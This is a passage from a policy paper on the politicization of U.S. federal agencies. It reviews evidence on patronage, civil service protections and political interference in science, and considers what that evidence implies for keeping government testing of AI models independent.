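Evidence from federal forecasting is mixed. Lewis cites studies by Krause and colleagues that found no difference in the accuracy of current-year forecasts between agencies with different designs. OMB's forecasts for some later years were more optimistic than those of the less politicized Social Security Administration. If politicization were the cause, one would expect each agency's optimism to rise and fall with its own level of politicization, but it did not.

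### Answering requests for information

PART scores depend on the government's judgment of itself. Wood and Lewis (2017), in *Agency Performance Challenges and Agency Politicization*, avoided that by giving agencies an identical task and timing them. On one day in May 2011, they sent two requests to each of 132 agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone ask for federal records. One asked for the agency's log of requests under the Act from the previous year. The other, meant to be politically sensitive, asked for a list of requests in which a political appointee had been personally involved. The law gives agencies 10 working days to confirm a request and 20 to decide on it.

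Wood and Lewis counted an agency as more politicized if it was close to the president, or if its office for handling records requests was part of the agency head's office. Agencies with the second arrangement took about 38 days to confirm a request, compared with 20 days for other agencies. Agencies in the Executive Office of the President took about 34 days longer than independent commissions to give a full answer. A few months earlier, Darrell Issa, the chairman of a House oversight committee, had asked many of the same agencies for almost the same records. Agencies answered him much faster than they answered private citizens, but the more politicized ones were also slower to answer him.

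The politicized agencies clearly differed from the others only in being slower to respond. When they did reply, they were no more likely to withhold records, demand improper fees or send the wrong documents. They were not especially slow with the sensitive request, which suggests that appointees were not holding up embarrassing answers. However, Wood and Lewis admit that the request may not have been sensitive enough to attract an appointee's attention. Wood and Lewis suspect that political leaders put people and money into policy work and let routine duties slip, or that these agencies are less well managed.

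The evidence is modest, as Wood and Lewis say. Each agency got only two requests, and the group closest to the president had only five agencies. Another measure of agencies' independence showed no effect. Answering requests is also a side task for most agencies, so the result may not carry over to their main work. Still, it suggests a risk for AI testing that is less dramatic than faked results. A testing agency under political pressure may publish its methods, answer outside researchers and correct old reports late or not at all, because these are side tasks too.

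### Vacancies, exits and skill

Frequent turnover among appointees also leaves posts empty. Christopher Piper and David Lewis, in *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?* (2023), linked leadership vacancies to lower agency performance, as rated by federal officials. Vacancies plausibly do harm, since an acting head has less authority to start long-term projects. But poor performance could also cause vacancies, because a struggling agency may find it harder to attract a nominee.

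Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis studied federal personnel records from 1988 to 2011 and found that senior career officials were more likely to leave after a new president took office, especially in agencies whose outlook differed from the president's. Some managers one level below them may have stayed longer, hoping to fill the vacant jobs. Below that level, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu found that changes of president had little effect on who stayed in the career service.

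The senior officials who leave after an election may be the ones who disagree most with the new president (those with a large b in the delegation model), and a president might count their departure as a gain. But they take their knowledge with them, and PART scores give some reason to think that experience in a particular bureau is hard to replace. Lewis found no benefit from having worked in a different federal department.

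The same survey that asked about PART also asked executives how much influence appointees and senior civil servants had over policy in their agency. Researchers can use the answers to test Gailmard and Patty's claim that officials learn only if their skill will shape decisions. Mark Richardson's "Politicization and Expertise" (2019) used a later round, from 2014, and linked politicization with career executives' plans to leave and with less investment in expertise. Both results match the theory, which predicts that some officials will leave and that others, less visibly, will stay but stop learning.

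Surveys also have weaknesses. Only a third of the executives answered in 2007 and 2008, although Lavertu and colleagues report that the career executives who did were representative of the group. People who say they intend to leave often don't. An executive who is unhappy for another reason may report both interference by appointees and a plan to leave. Personnel records avoid this problem, but they show only that someone left, not why they left or what they knew.

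### Departures since 2025

The journal *Science*, using government personnel data, counted more than 10,000 federal employees with doctorates in science, engineering and related fields who left in 2025, about one in seven of those employed at the end of 2024. Most federal employees who left that year resigned or retired, many after the administration offered them pay to go, and agencies dismissed far fewer.

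Losing experienced staff weakens an agency whether or not the cuts are politicized. A president who thinks the government employs too many people can shrink it without considering anyone's loyalty. Leaders who offer everyone the same deal to leave have little control over who accepts it, and people with good outside offers, including AI specialists, are probably the most likely to go.

In December 2025 the administration also announced the US Tech Force, a plan to hire about 1,000 technologists into government for two-year terms. Two years is long enough to learn a testing method and use it, and may be a sensible length for AI evaluation, where skills go out of date quickly. But it is about the same as the average tenure of the Senate-confirmed bureau chiefs in Lewis's data, and much shorter than that of the career chiefs. Someone on a two-year term also has less reason to learn how one agency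 works.

### Schedule Policy/Career

Political leaders can also gain control over career staff by making them easier to dismiss. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revived a plan to do this from the end of his first term, changing its name from Schedule F to Schedule Policy/Career. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, issued the final rule in February 2026. The rule covers career posts whose holders help make or advocate policy, or work in a confidential capacity. The office estimated that it would affect about 50,000 posts, around 2 percent of the federal workforce.

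Under the rule, agencies still hire for these posts on merit, and employees don't automatically leave when the president does. But they lose the usual procedures before a dismissal and the right to appeal it to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent body that hears such cases. The rule forbids agencies to dismiss people for their party or to demand personal loyalty to the president, and leaves the agencies to enforce these bans. The president decides which posts to move.

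The administration argues that officials who shape policy should answer to the people voters elected, and that the old procedures made it too hard to remove those who perform badly or obstruct lawful instructions. Some scholars make a related argument about performance. As Wood and Lewis summarize it, leaders who could hire, reward and remove people more easily would attract strong candidates who now choose private employers. This argument could apply to AI, where the government competes with companies that hire and promote much faster.

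Defenders also dispute the assumption that political control drives out skill. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Personnel Is Policy* gives the example of George Uhler, who became the government's chief steamboat inspector early in the twentieth century and kept the job for nearly twenty years under presidents of both parties. The example shows that a president free to choose can choose well, but a committee of marine engineers had recommended Uhler, and a newspaper at the time reported that no politicians were consulted. His technical knowledge and long tenure are roughly the traits associated with higher scores in Lewis's 2007 data.

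The state forecasts are the closest evidence on whether staff protection matters, and they count against the Schedule Policy/Career rule. Among offices whose director was chosen by the governor, those with merit staff made errors a little over half as large as those without. The comparison is imperfect because directors without merit staff could also hire outside the merit system, while Schedule Policy/Career keeps merit hiring. The larger errors may have come entirely from how staff were hired, rather than how easily they could be fired.

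The PART studies can't settle this either, because none compared protected career managers with unprotected ones. If agencies use the new power only against a few poor performers, scores like these might rise. If officials respond by leaving early or making less effort to learn, the government will lose the experience and long tenure that seemed to help. Gailmard and Patty's model implies that officials could start making less effort to learn before anyone is dismissed.

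Unions have challenged the policy in federal court, arguing that Congress gave career officials protections that a president can't remove by relabeling their jobs.

AI evaluators mostly do measurement, which should keep their jobs outside a category meant for policy work. But the testing center also writes guidance on how companies should test their models, and an administration could plausibly say that the people who draft it make policy. Senior evaluators, who decide what to test and sign the reports, would be the easiest to reclassify, and they are also the people whose independence matters most when a result is unwelcome.

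## Natural experiments on patronage and civil service reform

PART scores can't show whether appointees make programs worse, because presidents choose which programs get appointees. No government would agree to assign appointees to agencies at random, but close elections and the uneven spread of reforms sometimes come close to random assignment. Economists call these cases natural experiments.

Close-election studies compare towns where the ruling party barely won with towns where it barely lost. If a few dozen votes decided the result, the two groups should be alike on average in wealth, schools and everything else, so a later difference between them probably comes from the change of party. But the result applies only to towns with close elections.

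A before-and-after comparison needs a reform that reaches some offices and not others. Suppose errors fall from 100 to 90 in the reformed offices and rise from 100 to 110 in the rest. Researchers would credit the reform with preventing 20 errors, assuming that errors in the reformed offices would otherwise have risen to 110 too. They can't prove that assumption, but they can check whether errors followed similar trends in both groups before the reform.

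### Political jobs in Brazil and the British Empire

In Brazilian towns, a new mayor can fill jobs well below the top. *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations* (Colonnelli, Prem and Teso, 2020) used close elections to study public employees between 1997 and 2014. Political connections had a large effect on who got a public job, both among administrators and among staff who deal directly with the public. Political considerations also led to the hiring of less competent people. The delegation model assumed that loyalists know less than the experts they replace, and that seems to have been true on average in Brazil.

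Less competent hires don't necessarily make services worse, so it helps to measure the services directly. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022) did this with Brazilian school test scores in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*. When a new party narrowly won control of a town, it replaced managers and ordinary staff across several services, including schools. A year after the election, fourth-graders in these towns scored about 0.08 standard deviations lower than those in towns where the ruling party had narrowly held on, and eighth-graders about 0.05 lower, according to the American Economic Association's *Political turnover and education quality in Brazil* (2022). A drop of 0.08 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the national ranking to about the 47th percentile.

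Scores did not change at other local schools, which the mayor does not control, so it is unlikely that the towns that changed party were simply having a bad year. *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (Gallegos 2023) reproduced the main results with only minor differences in the calculations. But a new mayor changes more than the staff, so something other than the staff changes may have caused the decline. Even if the staff changes did cause it, the new staff may have been worse or just new to the job.

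*The Costs of Patronage* (Xu 2018) compares the same British colonial governors when they were and were not connected to the Secretary of State in charge of the Colonial Office, who could appoint governors at will until 1930. Xu counted a governor as connected to the minister if they shared ancestors, both belonged to the aristocracy, or had attended the same elite schools and universities. Connected governors earned about 10 percent more, according to Xu's Microeconomic Insights article, *The costs of public sector patronage*. Each colony's governorship had a fixed salary, so the extra pay came from getting a better colony, usually one that was larger, closer to London and less deadly for settlers.

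Governors served six-year terms, and ministers often changed during them, so Xu could compare the same governor in the same colony in years with and without a connected minister. In the connected years, governors raised 4 percent less tax revenue, mainly because they gave more tax exemptions to the settler elite. They also invested less in infrastructure and other public goods. In 1930 a reform limited the minister's discretion by involving an independent board, and afterwards the pay gap and the revenue gap disappeared.

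Low taxes are not always a sign of bad government, but it is hard to see why the right level should depend on whether a governor has a friend in London. The governors' ability hadn't changed, so they apparently had less reason to do the job well when a friend was judging them. The ally principle doesn't account for this, because it assumes that allies share the leader's aims and ignores the leader's willingness to forgive them.

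In *How Patronage Delivers*, political scientist Guillermo Toral (2023) argues that research has focused on the damage political appointments do to government and neglected the advantages of ties between politicians and their appointees. A mayor can watch, reward and punish an appointee more easily than a stranger. The two may also share goals, and a school head who knows the mayor can ask for help directly. Under some conditions, political appointments therefore make officials more accountable and improve services. Toral's evidence also comes from Brazilian towns.

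Toral's findings and those of Akhtari and colleagues could both be right. An appointee's connection to the mayor is useful while the mayor is in office, and Akhtari and colleagues measured what happened just after a change of party. Toral's findings are harder to reconcile with those of Xu, whose governors did worse while their patron was still in power. One possible explanation is that a Brazilian mayor answers to voters whose children attend the schools, and so has a reason to use personal connections to demand good results, while the Secretary of State did not answer to people in the colonies.

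*Political Accountability and Bureaucratic Selection* (León and Santos, 2024) supports this explanation with the design closest to a real experiment, because Brazilian towns were chosen for audits at random. It found that audits improved the quality of public employees. Politicians had more reason to perform well, so they put more effort into recruitment and relied less on patronage. If this carries over to AI, political control of model testing should do less harm when outsiders regularly check the results, because the president would then face some consequences for bad testing.

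### American post offices and customs houses

Before 1883, almost all federal jobs in the United States were political appointments, and postal clerks often lost theirs after an election. The Pendleton Act of that year required competitive exams for some of these jobs. In the postal service, it first applied to offices with at least 50 employees, which were in 23 large cities. In 1893, a presidential order extended it to 556 more cities.

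Aneja and Xu (2023), in *Strengthening State Capacity*, used this staggered start to compare mail delivery in 2,319 cities. They counted the letters each post office sent the wrong way. Clerks in a separate branch, the Railway Mail Service, recorded these errors, so an office could not make its own record look better. After the reform, errors fell by 15 to 20 percent relative to cities that the reform had not reached. Errors in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and the same pattern appeared after 1883 and again after 1893, which makes a coincidence less likely. The main concern is that reform reached bigger cities first, so Aneja and Xu controlled for each office's original size and checked that the reform did not coincide with faster growth of the telegraph or railroads.

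The evidence suggests that job security, rather than the exams, explains the improvement. Five years after reform, about half the staff of a typical reformed office were still patronage appointees. The new recruits were similar to the old ones in age, literacy and birthplace, although these are crude measures of ability. The offices also had no more staff and no less mail than before.

The clearest change was in turnover among postal workers, which the reform cut by 4.5 to 5 percentage points from a typical 18 percent a year. Most of the reduction came in presidential election years, when delivery also improved most. Patronage appointees already in their jobs stayed longer too. Each carrier in a reformed city handled 8 to 10 percent more mail. Roughly the same people seem to have done better work once they were less likely to lose their jobs after an election, much as Gailmard and Patty's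 model predicts.

In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Building better bureaucracy* (2024), Xu said it seems crazy that a president can't control workers by hiring and firing them, but called the power to do so "a double-edged sword" because politicians can abuse it.

The same law had disappointing results in the Customs Service, which collected more than half of federal revenue at the time. *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance* (Moreira and Pérez, 2021) compares customs districts that had at least 50 employees in 1883, and therefore had to use exams, with smaller districts that did not. New hires in the jobs that required an exam were 11 percentage points less likely to have come from unskilled work. Turnover over two years was 27 percent lower. Yet the reformed districts collected no more revenue per dollar spent, even over 20 years.

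Politicians seem to have avoided the law by hiring more people into jobs below a certain salary, which were exempt from the exams. The share of employees in these jobs nearly doubled. The collectors who ran the districts also remained political appointees, and Moreira and Pérez found signs that collectors affected results, partly from what happened when one died in office. In the published version of their paper, they call the reform's incomplete reach the key to its partial success (Moreira and Pérez 2024). Protections for the testing center's evaluators could fail in a similar way if leaders hired unprotected people to do the same work, or if an unprotected director decided which results to use.

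The customs result is weaker evidence against civil service reform than it first appears. The law reformed only eleven customs districts, too few to measure the effect precisely. Aneja and Xu point out that the customs data are also consistent with a gain as large as the one they found in post offices. Revenue per dollar spent also leaves out whether customs officers applied the tariff correctly or cleared goods quickly, which Moreira and Pérez could not measure. Accuracy and speed are closer than revenue to what one would want from an AI tester.

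The two pairs of researchers disagree about why fewer people left. Aneja and Xu describe the Pendleton Act as protecting staff from arbitrary dismissal. Moreira and Pérez say it did not give anyone tenure, and they think firing became less useful to politicians once they could no longer choose the replacement.

This matters for Schedule Policy/Career, which keeps merit hiring but removes most protection against dismissal. If Moreira and Pérez are right, merit hiring alone should prevent many political firings, which is a point in the administration's favor. But it removes only the motive of nineteenth-century party bosses, who fired clerks to give their jobs to supporters. An official today might fire an evaluator to punish an unwelcome result or warn the evaluator's colleagues, with little concern for who got the job next.

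### Procurement officers and the president's party

Today's career officials don't lose their jobs after every election, but they do get a new boss, often from a party they oppose. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) studies how this affects their work, using the natural experiment closest to the present federal government.

"Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations" (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) matches federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registration files to identify the likely party of almost two million employees. A political appointee was 49 percentage points more likely to be a Democrat under a Democratic president than under a Republican one. Among career officials, the party balance hardly changed with the president, so at any time a large share of them work for a president of the other party.

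Spenkuch and colleagues measured the performance of procurement officers, who award and supervise government contracts, because these officers do comparable work with results that can be counted. The data cover about 1.08 million contracts for services and construction from 2004 to 2019, handled by 15,187 officers outside the Defense Department. The main measure is the cost overrun, the final cost minus the agreed cost, divided by the agreed cost. The average overrun was 18.6 percent, which would bring a $100,000 contract to $118,600.

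A Democratic officer who worked throughout this period served under a Republican president until 2009, a Democrat until 2017, and then a Republican again. A Republican officer shared the president's party in the opposite years. Comparing each officer's contracts across these periods controls for lasting differences in skill, and comparing Democrats with Republicans at the same time controls for changes that affected everyone, such as a recession.

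Officers did worse when the other party held the White House. The table gives the results by type of contract. Size means expected cost, and a contract counts as predictable if overruns on that kind of purchase vary relatively little.

| Contracts | Average overrun | Extra overrun when the president is from the other party |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.6% | 1.1 points |
| Under $25,000 | 11.6% | 0.4 points (could be chance) |
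| $25,000 or more | 28.2% | 1.8 points |
| More predictable | 8.0% | 0.8 points |
| Less predictable | 29.0% | 1.3 points |

On a $1 million contract, the difference is about $18,000 on top of an expected overrun of $282,000. The effect was about the same size after the transitions from Bush to Obama and from Obama to Trump, so it doesn't seem to depend on one president or party. Contracts expected to last at least 148 days also ran later, by about 1.7 percent of their planned length.

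Spenkuch and colleagues conclude that political differences matter most for complex contracts, where an officer's effort counts for more. The comparison of large and small contracts supports this fairly well. The evidence from predictable and unpredictable contracts is weaker, because the gap between 0.8 and 1.3 points could easily be chance and the effect was larger for predictable contracts relative to the average overrun.

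The officers who were out of step with the president did not get more work or harder contracts, and their promotions depended on results in the same way as other officers' promotions. That leaves morale as a possible explanation. In more than five million responses to a government survey of federal employees from 2006 to 2020, Spenkuch and colleagues found that likely Democrats reported more effort, and more commitment to their agency's mission, under Democratic presidents. But the survey is anonymous and doesn't record party, so they had to estimate it from sex, minority status and department. They treat the morale explanation as suggestive, which seems right.

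These results support Moe's suspicion of career officials. Political disagreement can hurt the government's performance even when nobody leaks documents or sabotages a policy. Many of these contracts presumably had little to do with party politics, yet officers at odds with the president still managed them slightly worse. A neutral career service therefore has a drawback, as Spenkuch and colleagues say plainly. An evaluator who dislikes the president may likewise do less careful work without intending to.

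But the study doesn't show that replacing those officers would help. Spenkuch and colleagues compared the same officers under different presidents and did not observe anyone replacing career officers with loyal ones. Suppose half of the officers belong to each party and those out of step with the president add 1.1 points to overruns. The average increase is then 0.55 points under any president. A president who replaced all the opponents with equally skilled allies would cut this to zero, but the next president from the other party would inherit a staff made up entirely of opponents, and the increase would be 1.1 points. The average over the two presidencies would still be 0.55.

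To do better, each new president would have to replace the staff again. That would bring back election-year turnover, and the mail seems to have improved because that turnover fell. Even with a single replacement, the allies would have to be as skilled as the officers they replaced, and the Brazilian evidence gives some reason to doubt this.

A less disruptive remedy might be for leaders to manage career staff better. In the survey, employees who were politically aligned with the president reported more frequent and more constructive feedback from supervisors, and more trust. These differences were small, and the researchers couldn't tell whether supervisors treated these employees better or the employees asked for more advice. If better treatment explains part of the difference, leaders could reduce the harm from political disagreement without firing anyone.

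### How far the results apply to judging AI models

In all of these settings, researchers could count the results, whether misdirected letters, test scores, tax receipts or dollars. The results were also numerous and could be judged good or bad fairly soon.

Measuring what an AI model can do is partly like this, because a simulated break-in either succeeds or fails and another team can repeat the test. Judging risk is much less like this. An agency might judge a few dozen models a year, and if it holds one back, nobody learns what would have happened had the model been released. If it approves one and nothing goes wrong, the agency may have judged well or been lucky.

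Harm from politicized risk judgments would therefore be very hard to detect with these methods. Suppose politicization doubled the share of unsound judgments, from 10 percent to 20 percent. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 200 judgments each from politicized and insulated systems to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At 20 models a year, that would take ten years under each system, and someone would still have to know which judgments were sound. For a long time, then, the absence of measurable harm would be weak evidence that political control was working.

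Patronage could affect AI testing more than it affected mail or contracts. Another branch of the postal service could see a post office's errors, so a leader who filled the office with supporters risked embarrassment. Few outsiders can see the errors in a classified AI test, so leaders have less reason to avoid appointing supporters. AI evaluators also use a great deal of judgment, which suggests a larger effect if Spenkuch and colleagues are right that political differences matter more where officials use more judgment.

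There are also reasons to expect smaller effects. A mail clerk's knowledge of routes probably stayed useful for years, while testing methods may go out of date quickly, so losing an experienced tester may do less harm. Modern evaluators have better job options elsewhere than nineteenth-century clerks did, so the threat of dismissal may frighten them less, although it may make them quicker to leave.

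A tired or resentful procurement officer wastes some money, but a tired or resentful AI evaluator would probably make models look safer than they are, because they would make fewer attempts to draw out a model's abilities and so find fewer of them. Careless checks for leaked test answers would have the opposite effect, by making models look more capable, but skipping hard attempts is probably the more tempting shortcut. Evaluators could put in less effort because they dislike the president, or equally because they have seen leaders ignore their work.

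Insulation from politics may also suit some AI jobs better than others. Aneja and Xu suspect that its benefits depend on how senior officials are and on how much their agency's mission changes with the party in power. Delivering letters and counting successful break-ins in a test of an AI model are much the same jobs under any president. Deciding whether to delay a model depends more on the president, because presidents can reasonably disagree about how much risk to accept. The evidence for insulating clerks therefore applies better to testers than to the officials who make release decisions.

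Judging from Xu's study of the British Empire, limits on patronage may matter most in senior posts, because their holders make decisions with wide consequences. Politicians could still make release decisions, since an independent board can check whether a candidate is qualified to run the testing center without deciding what the government should do with the test results.

Some of the officials who matter most for AI are missing from the modern data. Spenkuch and colleagues had to leave out the Defense Department, which accounts for about a third of federal service and construction contracts, because its personnel records were not public. The department includes the NSA, whose director decides which models count as "covered".

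None of these researchers observed leaders changing a technical finding, which is what critics of the White House's role in testing fear most. The colonial tax exemptions come closest. Governors with a friend in London granted more exemptions to an influential group, and they granted fewer after the friend left office. The equivalent in AI would be an agency that went easier on companies with friends in the White House. Xu could detect the favoritism because the colonies kept accounts that historians could later read. To detect it in AI, outsiders would need each model's test results and the government's decision about that model.

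## How health, disaster and nuclear agencies fared under political pressure

Investigators who study a single agency can sometimes catch a leader changing a technical finding, because they can recover the emails and ask the scientists what happened next. Case histories can show how interference works but not how common it is, because few people write histories of agencies where nothing went wrong.

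Official records don't help much in estimating how often political interference happens either. For *Scientific Integrity* (2022), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, asked four federal health agencies about internal allegations of political interference in science from 2010 to 2021. The agencies had received none. GAO then interviewed 16 employees at three of the agencies and opened a confidential hotline. Employees at all three described incidents they had seen as possible interference but had not reported. Some feared retaliation, some didn't know how to report it, and some assumed their leaders already knew. GAO did not verify the accounts, but they are reason enough not to conclude from the lack of reports that no interference occurred.

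### FEMA and Hurricane Katrina

Administrations had long given political supporters jobs at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates federal help after disasters. In 1992 a House committee called the agency a "political dumping ground." Its reputation recovered under James Lee Witt, whom Bill Clinton appointed in 1993. Witt was Clinton's political ally, but he had also run emergency management in Arkansas.

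George W. Bush put his campaign manager, Joe Allbaugh, in charge of FEMA. Allbaugh brought in a friend, Michael Brown, who had worked for the International Arabian Horse Association. Brown became head of FEMA in 2003. In a study published just after Katrina, Lewis wrote that FEMA had an "appointee-laden management structure", according to Government Executive's *Agencies run by career execs get better management grades*. In bureaus with a political chief, 10 to 33 percent of the other executives were also appointees, compared with 3 percent in bureaus with a career chief.

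Government forecasters predicted Katrina's path accurately, and the director of the National Hurricane Center warned federal leaders on August 28, 2005 that water might come over New Orleans's levees. The storm struck the next morning. Marty Bahamonde, a FEMA press officer and the agency's only employee in the city, flew over it that evening and told Brown by phone that a levee had broken. FEMA did not formally ask the Transportation Department for buses until early on August 31, while thousands of people waited in the Superdome. Katrina killed about 1,400 people. Brown's superiors recalled him to Washington on September 9, and he resigned three days later.

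Patronage was only one of FEMA's problems. In 2003 it had become part of the new Department of Homeland Security, which gave priority to terrorism, and experienced staff had left. The city and state also evacuated people late, and the Army Corps of Engineers had built the levees that failed. A more experienced director might have got buses to the Superdome a day or so earlier. That would have mattered a great deal to the people there, but it wouldn't have prevented the flooding.

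In 2006 Congress required FEMA's administrator to have knowledge of emergency management and at least five years of executive experience. Bush signed the law but objected that it limited his choice. Presidents have still relied on acting heads. After Trump suggested abolishing FEMA, its acting head, Cameron Hamilton, told a House committee in May 2025 that doing so would not be in the public's interest, and the administration removed him the next day.

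### The CDC's weekly report

In February 2020 Nancy Messonnier, a senior scientist at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), spoke frankly about the danger of the new coronavirus while Trump was playing it down. Within weeks the agency had largely disappeared from public briefings. The Associated Press (2020) reported, from interviews with half a dozen officials, that the White House placed two political appointees at the CDC's Atlanta headquarters in June. Neither had a public health background. One, Nina Witkofsky, soon became the CDC's acting chief of staff, and the other sat in on scientific meetings. Past administrations had also wanted more say over what the CDC published, but they had kept their overtly political appointees in Washington.

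The fight centered on the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*, the CDC's main scientific publication. Before the pandemic, CDC staff followed an unwritten custom of telling outsiders only the titles of forthcoming articles. According to GAO's *CARES Act* (2023), the CDC began sharing summaries and full drafts with people elsewhere in government, including political appointees, in May 2020. Officials explained the change as part of a whole-of-government pandemic response. For the rest of the year, an appointee outside the CDC asked for edits to articles before publication. The editor later told House investigators that she had been told to delete one of the emails requesting edits.

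House Democrats concluded that appointees had changed or delayed some of the reports. But the Associated Press said it wasn't clear how much the two appointees in Atlanta had affected the CDC's work. The CDC returned to its old practice on January 20, 2021, the day Joe Biden took office.

GAO used this episode as one of six case studies for a panel of 11 experts. Three took place under Trump and three under Biden. In one of the Biden cases, the CDC's published guidance on reopening schools included wording suggested by a teachers' union. The CDC's director defended this as normal consultation and said the agency had sought comments from more than 50 groups. GAO did not ask the panel to decide whether interference had occurred in any of the six cases.

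### The FDA's bad authorization and its good one

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can temporarily allow an unapproved treatment in an emergency. In March 2020 Trump said trials of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, were producing encouraging results against COVID-19 and that Americans would have it almost immediately. About a week later, another unit of the same department, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), asked the FDA to authorize the drug. The FDA agreed within two days, on evidence that several of its former officials called largely anecdotal. It withdrew the authorization about three months later, after a large randomized trial found no benefit. BARDA's director, Rick Bright, lost his post in April and filed a whistleblower complaint saying he had been punished for resisting pressure to make the drug widely available.

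In August the FDA authorized blood plasma from recovered patients on the eve of the Republican convention. Its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, said the treatment would save 35 of every 100 patients, confusing a relative reduction in deaths with an absolute one. A drop from 12 deaths to 8 in every 100 patients is a relative reduction of a third, but it saves four people. Hahn admitted the mistake within days. The scientists' numbers were intact, and Hahn, a political appointee, introduced the error when he presented them.

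The vaccine decision went differently. In June 2020 the FDA published guidance that a COVID-19 vaccine should prevent at least half of cases. In September it drafted a further requirement for emergency authorization, that at least half of trial participants be followed for at least two months after their final dose. This made authorization before the November election almost impossible. Trump said the White House might not approve the guidance, and his staff held it for about two weeks. On October 6 the FDA put the criteria into its briefing papers for a public meeting of its outside vaccine advisers, and the White House cleared the guidance the same day.

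Pfizer applied on November 20, once it had the two months of data. The advisers met in public on December 10, and the FDA authorized the vaccine the next day. According to press reports, the White House chief of staff had told Hahn to authorize it that day or resign, which Hahn disputed. The FDA already had the evidence by then, so any threat could have changed the timing by a day or two at most.

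Several things seem to have protected the standard. The FDA had set it as a number before anyone knew the trial results, so lowering it later would have been obvious. The agency had already told the companies about it, and they had their own reasons to want it. They needed healthy people to trust the product, and in September nine chief executives had publicly promised not to apply until large trials showed that their vaccines were safe and effective. The FDA could publish the standard through its advisory meeting, a route the White House didn't control. Peter Marks, the career official in charge of vaccines, had said he would resign if the agency approved a vaccine without proof, and eight senior career directors had defended its scientific standards in a newspaper article. Hahn backed them, although he had given way on hydroxychloroquine.

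Almost none of these safeguards applied to the hydroxychloroquine decision. The applicant was another part of the government, no numerical standard existed, and the FDA held no public meeting.

An AI testing center could copy some of these protections. It could publish the score at which a model counts as dangerous before testing any model, and outside advisers could discuss the results in public where secrecy allows. Industry support would be harder to reproduce. A vaccine maker loses its market if the public distrusts the regulator, while an AI developer racing rivals may gain more from an early release than from a demanding test.

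The Biden White House also got ahead of the FDA in August 2021, when it announced a date for general booster shots before the FDA and the CDC had reviewed the evidence. Two senior FDA vaccine officials announced that they were leaving and co-signed a journal article arguing that the general population did not yet need boosters. The FDA's advisers voted against general boosters, and the agency at first authorized them only for older and higher-risk people.

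### Vaccine advisers and integrity rules since 2025

In 2020 the president's team wanted the FDA to move faster on vaccines, but from 2025 political leaders pushed the other way. The new health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., was a longtime critic of vaccines. Peter Marks, the FDA's top vaccine official, left under pressure in March 2025 and wrote that Kennedy wanted "subservient confirmation" of false claims.

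In June 2025, Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on who should get which vaccines. He said they had too many conflicts of interest and that only a clean sweep would restore public trust. He named replacements within days, several of them critics of vaccines. In December the new committee voted to end the recommendation that every newborn get a hepatitis B shot, leaving the decision to parents and doctors when the mother tests negative. The CDC adopted the change. In March 2026 a federal judge suspended most of the new members' appointments, along with the committee's votes.

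The White House fired the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, in August 2025, less than a month after the Senate confirmed her. She told senators that Kennedy had demanded she promise in advance to approve the committee's recommendations and dismiss career vaccine officials without cause. Kennedy denied asking for blanket approval. Three of the agency's most senior officials immediately resigned in protest. If Monarez is right, this is close to a pure case of politicization, because Kennedy wanted her to commit to conclusions before anyone had presented the evidence.

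The FDA's case in the same year is less clear. Vinay Prasad, who replaced Marks, overruled career reviewers who had favored broader approval of two COVID-19 vaccines. He argued that new trials were needed to show a benefit for healthy younger people, and many European countries already offered the shots mainly to older and high-risk people. The FDA released his memos explaining his reasons along with the reviewers' views, so outsiders can judge both. GAO's experts had recommended similar disclosure when a political official stops, delays or alters a normal agency process.

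After GAO's 2022 recommendations, the CDC, the FDA, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and their parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), revised their scientific integrity policies in 2023 and 2024 to define political interference and explain how to report it. The administration rescinded the NIH policy in March 2025, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Trump Administration Withdraws NIH Scientific Integrity Policy*. In May, Trump ordered agencies to restore the integrity policies in force at the end of his first term. The White House said in *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025) that the order would stop people from misusing science "to justify political ends". The order put a "senior appointee" in each agency in charge of enforcement, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental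 Justice Tracker* (2025). A scientist's complaint that an appointee had interfered would therefore be handled in a process run by another appointee.

HHS kept its policy's ban on political interference. In 2026 it added support for publishing raw data and registering study plans in advance, according to its report to the White House (HHS, 2026). Both practices make it harder for a leader to suppress a result, because the data and the plan are public. But few employees had taken the optional training on the reporting rules. By March 2025, according to GAO, 131 people at the CDC, 120 at the FDA and 175 at NIH had done so, though each agency employed well over 10,000.

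### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Unlike FEMA and the health agencies, which always answered to the president, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, was historically independent. Congress set it up in the 1970s to separate safety regulation from the promotion of nuclear power, and some proposals for an AI regulator use it as a model. Its five commissioners could be removed only for cause, and the White House did not review its rules. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that supports new reactors, gives some reasons for this independence: the rules need specialized expertise, mistakes can have serious consequences, and frequent political changes could disrupt critical infrastructure.

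Most of that ended within about 18 months. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) describes the first year. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their significant rules for White House review. In May he signed an order calling for a complete revision of the NRC's rules and setting 18-month deadlines for reviewing reactor designs. In June he fired a Democratic commissioner, Christopher Hanson, by email. Hanson, who had spoken out against cuts to the federal workforce, called the dismissal illegal. A year later *Trump v. Slaughter* removed the legal basis for such complaints.

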